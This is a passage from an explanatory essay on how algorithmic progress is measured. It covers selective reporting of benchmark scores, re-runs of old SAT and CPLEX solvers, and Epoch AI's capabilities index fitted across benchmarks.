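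This affects how to read the survey's main finding, that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. Grace acknowledges that the physics simulations were selected to show gains from software, and that mixed integer programming attracted attention because it improved rapidly. Both estimates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Grace argues that an optimistic sample is still useful for showing the fast end of progress, provided that readers interpret it that way. As an estimate of the typical rate, it will be too high.

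### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is for everyone to report results on every benchmark in a fixed core set. Such a rule evidently needs checking. From about 2006 to 2011, the UCR archive gave access only to researchers who informally promised to test on all its data sets, but according to Dau and colleagues, some tested on only a few and may have avoided citing the archive to hide this. A larger core set also helps protect against accidental selection. In Roque and colleagues' experiment, the risk of naming the wrong method as best fell by about 40% when the number of data sets rose from three to six.

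However, a fixed core of benchmarks can no longer show progress once the best programs have nearly perfect scores, and researchers who know the tests in advance may tune their programs to them. Organisers can add harder benchmarks, but they should choose them before seeing how the newest programs do, and keep the old ones long enough to have results on both.

When a table has gaps, an analyst can calculate bounds on a program's average by filling in the best and worst possible values for the missing scores. Suppose a program scores 85% on two benchmarks and has no reported score on two others, and all four are scored from 0 to 100%. Its average is between 42.5% and 92.5%, which is too wide a range to be of much use. Rosters are scored by penalties, which have no fixed upper limit, so their worst case is unbounded.

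An assumption about the authors can narrow the range. In the example with benchmarks D to G, suppose that the 2008 team would have published any score that beat the old program's 100. Its missing scores on F and G must then be at least 100, and its average over the four benchmarks is at least

(80 + 90 + 100 + 100) ÷ 4 = 92.5

The true improvement is therefore at most 7.5%, half the apparent 15% in the published scores. It was actually zero, which is within this bound. The calculation is only as reliable as its assumption, which readers can see and judge.

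Another method is to weight each published result by one divided by its chance of being reported. In the example with 80 benchmarks, teams published every success and a quarter of their failures. Each published failure therefore stands for four, and the corrected share of successful attempts is

20 ÷ (20 + 5 × 4) = 50%

This answer is right only because the example supplies the true chances. An analyst who guessed that teams publish half of their failures would get 67%. Estimating the chance properly requires a record of all attempts. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena's operators to provide something close to this by permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants. LMArena promised less. If a company tests more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score will count as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. This would reduce the effect of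 luck, but it wouldn't reveal how the other variants scored.

Models that fill gaps from the pattern of the known scores also need assumptions about reporting. Weighting also cannot correct for a kind of result that never appears. If the teams in the example had published none of their failures, the figure would contain 20 falling lines and no flat line to give more weight.

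## Re-running old programs and fitting a common scale

If the old programs still work, researchers can re-run them to fill gaps in the record table where nobody published a score. If the programs are lost or too expensive to run, an analyst can fit a statistical model to the published scores and use it to estimate the missing ones.

### Old SAT solvers on new computers, and the reverse

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared the effects of better machines and better programs. They ran three old SAT solvers and three recent ones on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved for each combination of old and new solvers and computers.

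| Solver and year | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff, 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege, 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose, 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL, 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat, 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The recent solvers solved 94 problems on average on the old computer, while the old solvers solved 80 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

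The other two combinations show that this gain can't be divided uniquely between hardware and solvers. Old solvers on the old computer averaged 53 problems and recent solvers on the new one averaged 191, a gain of 138. Replacing the computer first adds 27 problems, and replacing the solvers then adds 111. In the opposite order, the solvers add 41 and the computer adds 97. Hardware accounts for 20% or 70% of the gain, depending on which change comes first. Running times might divide more neatly, because independent speed-ups multiply, but gains in the number of problems solved within a time limit don't.

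Some of the counted answers were also wrong. Biere, Fleury and colleagues point out in *The SAT Museum* (2023) that zChaff and Grasp both called one problem satisfiable when it isn't. They found conflicting answers for both teams, and argue that correcting them makes the recent solvers look much better than Fichte and colleagues reported. If so, the conclusion about algorithms still holds, but the numbers in the table need correcting.

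### One experiment, two very different speed-ups

The largest re-run of a single program is Robert Bixby's test of CPLEX. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes how he recompiled twelve versions, from the first that could handle mixed integer programming to version 11, for a set of identical computers. Each version had 30,000 seconds per problem. The chapter gives the number of problems as 1,892, not the 1,852 usually quoted.

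The figure of 1,852 appears in an account by Lodi, which Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. Lodi's account has the same first and last versions and the same time limit, so it probably describes the same experiment. The 1991 version solved 15.0% of the problems to proven optimality, and the 2007 version solved 67.1%.

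The two accounts report very different speed-ups. Bixby compared each version with the next, using only problems that at least one of the two versions had solved and counting an unsolved problem as 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the geometric mean speed-ups from these comparisons gives a factor of over 29,000. Lodi compared the first version directly with the last on 1,734 problems and found an average speed-up of 67.9 times.

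An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Problem | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Hard | Not solved | Not solved | 300 seconds |

Neither version 1 nor version 2 solved the hard problem, so the comparison between them leaves it out and gives a speed-up of 100. From version 2 to version 3, the speed-up is 1 on the easier problem and 100 on the hard one, with a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two steps gives a total speed-up of 1,000, but comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives 100 on each problem and therefore a mean of 100.

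The direct comparison overstates version 1's speed, because it counts the hard problem as 30,000 seconds when the true time might be years. The product treats the hard problem as if it also became 100 times faster between versions 1 and 2, which nobody measured. The true speedup for CPLEX could lie between 67.9 and 29,000, but we can't tell where from the data.

This matters for Grace's survey, which reports that some programs of this kind doubled in speed every year. A factor of 29,000 over 16 years works out to 1.9 times a year, close to a doubling, while a factor of 67.9 over the same period works out to only 1.3 times a year.

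*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* adds that the chief executive of a solver company designed and analysed the test, and had an incentive to show large progress. It still considers the estimate conservative, because the time limit makes the early versions look better than they were. That argument clearly applies to the direct comparison, but less clearly to the product.

Version 6.0 was not clearly faster than its predecessor, but version 6.5 was about ten times as fast as 6.0. Bixby attributes the jump to about thirty years of published research that commercial programs had hardly used. A curve dated by publications would therefore place much of this progress earlier than a curve dated by software releases.

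### Keeping unsolved problems separate

Koch and colleagues warn that an experimenter can produce any speed-up by adding problems that the old programs can't solve and raising the time limit, so they reported such problems separately. For each remaining problem, they compared the fastest program from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020.

The newer programs were about 50 times as fast at mixed integer programming and about nine times as fast at linear programming, the simpler case in which no quantity has to be a whole number. These figures leave out the largest gains. A standard collection of 240 mixed integer problems includes 149 that no old program solved within 24 hours, and many of those now take seconds.

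To measure the contribution of hardware, Koch and colleagues timed a CPLEX routine that takes exactly the same number of steps in the old and new versions. On 16 problems, the average time fell from 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III to 56 seconds on a modern processor, a speed-up of about 20. When other work kept the rest of the modern processor busy, the time rose to 121 seconds, which cut the speed-up to about 9. A record of a re-run therefore needs to include what else the computer was doing, even when the computer itself is known.

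Multiplying 20 by 50 gives a total speed-up of about 1,000 for mixed integer programming. The split between hardware and algorithms is again approximate, because part of the factor of 50 depends on using eight processor cores at once, which the old programs mostly could not do.

Taking the fastest program for each problem also favours the period with more programs, which for mixed integer problems was the new one, with three programs against two. Like the best-so-far series, the method makes sense for a user who owns all the programs, but it doesn't measure how much any one program improved.

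### The SAT Museum and its visible declines

Biere and colleagues collected SAT solvers from three decades, mostly competition winners, and repaired them to run on modern systems. They ran the solvers on identical computers, using problems from six competitions and allowing 5,000 seconds per problem. The table uses their full results for eight of the solvers.

| Solver and year | Solved of 300 problems from 2011 | Solved of 400 problems from 2019 | Solved of 400 problems from 2022 |
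|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1997 | 35 | 2 | 7 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 103 | 32 | 47 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 193 | 178 | 190 |
| PrecoSAT, 2009 | 200 | 154 | 173 |
| CryptoMiniSat, 2010 | 200 | 169 | 170 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 242 | 258 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 245 | 251 | 284 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk, 2022 | 249 | 256 | 281 |

Biere and colleagues wanted to refute a claim by Marques-Silva and others that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades. Their results show clear long-run improvement, with slow progress in most years and a larger jump every three to five years.

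Because every solver attempted every problem, the table also shows declines. On the 2022 problems, the 2021 solver solved 284 and the 2022 solver solved 281, even though the 2022 solver had won that year's competition. A best-so-far series would read 276, 284, 284. The newer solver solved more satisfiable formulas (141 against 138) but fewer unsatisfiable ones (140 against 146).

A difference of three problems in 400 is too small to establish a real loss of ability, since a slightly faster computer might reverse it. But it fits a concern raised by Biere and colleagues, that developers test their solvers on problems from earlier competitions. The 2022 solver is a modified version of the 2021 one. It beat its predecessor by 290 to 284 on the 2021 problems, which its developers could have used for tuning, and fell behind only on the 2022 problems, which they had not seen.

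PrecoSAT and CryptoMiniSat, the winners of 2009 and 2010, show a much larger decline. Each solved seven more of the 2011 problems than MiniSat, the 2008 winner, but on the 2022 problems they solved 17 and 20 fewer than MiniSat, respectively. Whether they count as progress over MiniSat therefore depends on the year of the test problems. Part of CryptoMiniSat's decline may come from a fault in the program rather than a weaker method, because it stopped without an answer before its time ran out on 36 of the 2022 problems. PrecoSAT did this only once.

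### Lost code and problems chosen with hindsight

Old software is hard to find and to run. Fichte and colleagues compare the search for it to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of the solver siege seems to be lost, and they could not get a surviving copy of another solver, BerkMin, to run. Biere and colleagues later got BerkMin working with help from its developers. Koch and colleagues found that programs from 2001 failed on one of their newer systems, and they consider 20 years about the limit for comparing old programs with new ones.

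An old program that starts may still malfunction. Several old SAT solvers had fixed limits on the length of a line or clause (one of the conditions that make up a formula) and cut off anything longer without warning. They then solved a different problem from the one in the file and could quickly give a wrong answer. The repairs in the SAT Museum run to 9,758 lines, but even after them the solver siege stopped without an answer on 102 of the 400 problems from 2022. An old program's low score on modern problems can therefore reflect the size of the files as much as the quality of the algorithm.

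The surviving programs are also unrepresentative, because people keep winners and forget the rest. The SAT Museum mostly includes one winner per year. It can show that one winner was worse than the previous one, but it contains few of the ordinary entries that would show what a typical team achieved.

Researchers who re-run old programs still have to choose which problems to run them on. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older collection because modern solvers finished nearly all of it within a second. They rejected many recent problems because the files were too large for the old computer. The remaining problems were suitable for comparing solvers from the two periods, but they can't represent the problems of either period.

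The choice of problems has a large effect on the measured speed-up. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison of the 2002 and 2012 versions of CPLEX on 2,928 problems. The average speed-up was 4.71 overall, but up to 78.6 on the problems that were hard for the older version. Part of that difference is probably luck, since a problem can be hard for one version by accident. Gurobi Optimization (2015) reports a production planning problem that took 29.8 days with the first CPLEX and 59.1 seconds with the 2003 version on the same computer, but a single problem chosen for a presentation doesn't indicate the average speed-up.

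Progress on competition problems may not carry over to other uses. Biere and colleagues mention a study that used the winning programs from the 2016 to 2020 competitions as components in programs for a related optimisation problem. The winners were no better than the much older MiniSat, except on two families of problems.

### Nurse rostering without a re-run

A re-run would be especially useful for nurse rostering, where the data behind Grace's curve came from runs on different computers with different time limits. In his thesis, Faasse compared state-of-the-art algorithms by tabulating the scores from their papers, without running the programs again. He concluded that differences in the problems, computers and time limits made it hard to tell which algorithms were better.

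The published scores show how much the time limit matters. On the test problems that Curtois and Qu introduced in 2014, methods built around integer programming do very well when given an hour. With ten minutes, they lead a good local search program by less, and they lose to it on the larger problems.

Faasse then wrote new versions of the most promising components and tested them on nine data sets from a Dutch hospital. Building the starting roster shift by shift worked much better than building it nurse by nurse. He also compared two methods for improving the roster. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse roster to escape a dead end, did slightly better than variable neighbourhood search, which switches between kinds of change.

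A study in which one person programs all the ideas for the same problems and computer is a fair test of those ideas, but it doesn't show whether the programs of 2024 are better than those of 2004. To test that, someone would have to find the old programs or rebuild them from their descriptions, and a rebuilt program may be better or worse than the original.

### How a common scale links separate tests

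The alternative to running the programs is to estimate how they would have done. Epoch AI's capabilities index does this for AI models with a formula from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each AI model has one ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% on average when its ability equals the difficulty. As ability rises, the score follows an S-curve from near 0% to near 100%, and the slope determines how steep the middle of the curve is. Rearranging the formula gives

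ability − difficulty = log(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

with natural logarithms. Suppose three programs have taken an easy test and a hard test, both with a slope of 1, and two of the six scores are missing.

| Program | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | missing |
| Y | missing | 73% |
| Z | 88% | 50% |

Only differences count, so the difficulty of the easy test can be set to 0. The calculation then has four steps:

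1. X scores 73% on the easy test. Since log(0.73 ÷ 0.27) is about 1, X has an ability of 1.
2. Z scores 88% on the easy test. Since log(0.88 ÷ 0.12) is about 2, Z has an ability of 2.
3. Z scores 50% on the hard test, so its difficulty equals Z's ability, which is 2.
4. Y scores 73% on the hard test, which puts Y one unit above its difficulty, at 3.

X and Y have the same published score, but Y is two units more able. The estimates also fill the missing cells. X's expected score on the hard test is 27%, and Y's on the easy test is 95%.

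The estimates from the hard test depend on Z's score. If Z had scored 60% instead of 50%, the test's difficulty would be 1.6 and Y's ability would be 2.6, even with Y's score unchanged. The estimates also depend on the test's slope. With Z at 50%, Y's ability would be 4 if the slope were 0.5 and 2.5 if it were 2. These four scores are not enough to estimate the slope, so a real application needs many programs that have taken more than one test.

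### Epoch AI's data and estimates

The first full version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, covering about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit estimates 253 numbers from these scores, about one for every five scores, choosing values that keep the squared differences between predicted and actual scores small. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ability of 1.60 on the resulting scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

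The current index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a more convenient scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts two smaller versions of GPT-5, mini and nano, at about 142 and 139. The fit is now Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model. The published range has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions hold. The two reference models have no range because their scores are fixed by definition.

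The benchmarks ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine learning tasks) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. The same rise in raw score therefore represents a smaller gain in ability on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

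Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new scores may shift the published estimates for models whose own scores haven't changed. Any shift is likely to be slight, because the fit spreads the influence of one result over many. Dividing by the worst recorded score has a similar weakness, but with that method a single bad result can halve the height of a line.

### The frontier as a best-so-far series

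*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures the speed of progress using only models that had the highest estimated ability when they came out. Their ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 points a year on the current scale. The data end in November 2025, so the estimate doesn't cover models released in 2026.

This frontier is a best-so-far series of abilities, so it hides declines just as a best-so-far series of scores does. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 with an estimated ability of 2.28, and GPT-4.5 in February 2025 with an estimated ability of 2.09. The frontier trend leaves out GPT-4.5 because it scored lower, but readers can still compare the two models because the paper lists both abilities. The drop may reflect a different goal, since o1, unlike GPT-4.5, spends extra computation on reasoning before it answers.

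Picking the highest estimates also tends to pick models whose ability the fit has overestimated. Similarly, when a model has several scores on one benchmark from different test settings, the fit uses the highest, which favours models that people have tested in many settings.

The frontier trend covers all causes of progress, including larger training runs. To separate out algorithms, the paper estimates how ability rises with computation within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. On average, ability rises by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of computation. At a fixed amount of computation, the ability of frontier models rose by 0.297 units a year. The computation needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

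e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This figure is very uncertain. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

### How well the scale holds up

The trend in ability is more robust than the estimate for algorithms. When the researchers repeated the fit 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median trend was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark as the reference point changed little. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did, so the exact shape of the curve matters less than one might expect.

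The estimates also explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure not used in the fit, among models held back for the test. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

The starting date makes more difference. Most of the data are from 2023 or later, and adding the sparse earlier scores lowers the trend from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower in the earlier years, or the early estimates may be poor. In the fit, progress speeds up in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But the same procedure found a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none, so this result alone is weak evidence that progress accelerated.

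Estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are also weak. Almost all models score near zero on them, where the S-curve is flat and a large difference in ability hardly changes the score. The researchers think the fit overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty. The current index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which removes models with only uninformative scores.

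### Is there one ability?

The formula gives each model a single ability, so it treats a model that is better at coding as better at everything else. This is roughly right. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and finds a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics.

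These correlations exaggerate the case a little, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. They don't show that the best coding model of a given year is also the best at mathematics.

The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models recognise places in pictures. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second factor, strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness".

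Specialisation does most damage when it affects the models that link two benchmarks. In the example with X, Y and Z, if the hard test is about coding and Z is unusually good at coding, Z might score 73% on it instead of 50%. The fitted difficulty of the test is then only 1, and Y's fitted ability falls from 3 to 2. Y would look no better than Z, and no one could detect the mistake from the table. With dozens of linking models, such errors partly cancel out, unless most of the links come from one developer.

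Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. They are useful for comparing models, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them for long-term trends within a field, because their benchmark difficulties come from the general index or a similar joint fit.

### Are the gaps harmless?

More than 80% of the cells in the original table were empty, and the fit ignores them. That does little harm if a gap depends only on the model's ability or the benchmark's difficulty, because the formula accounts for both. For example, evaluators have little reason to test a weak model on the hardest mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions that the organisation prioritises frontier models and covers smaller ones less thoroughly, which leaves gaps of this type.

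Selective reporting does more harm. Suppose a model with an ability of 2 takes eight tests, each with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. Because of chance and small differences in skill, it scores 40%, 45%, 55% and 60% on two tests each. The average is 50%, so the fit correctly estimates its ability at 2. If the developer publishes only the best four scores, the model still meets a four-score minimum, but its average rises to 57.5% and its estimated ability to 2.3. At 0.55 units a year, the extra 0.3 would look like more than six months of frontier progress.

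Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering scores, so it runs several benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report good and bad scores alike. These scores matter more to the index than their number suggests, because they connect models and benchmarks through results that developers did not select. When a model's scores come mainly from its developer, its position on the scale deserves less trust than the published range implies.

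### Could the nurse-rostering table support a scale?

An S-curve suits percentages, but roster penalties have no upper limit. One could fit their logarithms instead:

log(penalty) = level of the benchmark − quality of the algorithm

Fitting a common scale to Grace's 16 algorithms and 48 benchmarks leaves 63 unknowns once one algorithm is fixed as the reference. Most of the table's 768 cells were empty, so it had fewer than 384 scores. A benchmark with only one result adds one score and one unknown, so it provides no information about the algorithms.

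This formula can't handle perfect scores either, and extreme weights would distort the results. A fit might still be worth trying on benchmarks with many results, but it couldn't correct for differences in hardware or for failures that teams never published.

### Cost, coverage and declines

| | Re-running the programs | Fitting a common scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Often years of computer time, plus the work of repairing old code | Seconds of computing once someone has collected the scores |
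| Programs covered | Only those that still run | Any program with enough published scores |
| Missing scores | Measured | Estimated, assuming one ability and harmless gaps |
| Test conditions | The same for every program | Whatever each source used |
| Declines | Visible on each problem | Visible as a lower ability, but a decline on one benchmark may disappear into the average |

Re-running old programs takes far more computing time than fitting a common scale. Bixby's test needed 22,704 runs of up to 30,000 seconds each, which could have taken a single computer almost 22 years. The fit in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes several seconds, although it relies on tests that other people had already run.

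Re-running is better when the programs survive and the question is whether algorithms improved. It also reveals declines much better. The SAT Museum showed that the 2022 solver gained on satisfiable formulas and lost on unsatisfiable ones, whereas a single fitted ability score would have combined the two results. Outsiders cannot re-run AI models that a developer has withdrawn, so a fitted scale may be the only way to compare those models with later ones.

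The two methods also work well together, because a few new runs in the right cells can correct a whole scale. In the example with X, Y and Z, the slope of the hard test is the least certain number, and running X on that test would settle it. A score of 27% would confirm the slope of 1 and leave Y's ability at 3, while a score of 12% would mean a slope of 2 and lower Y's ability to 2.5.
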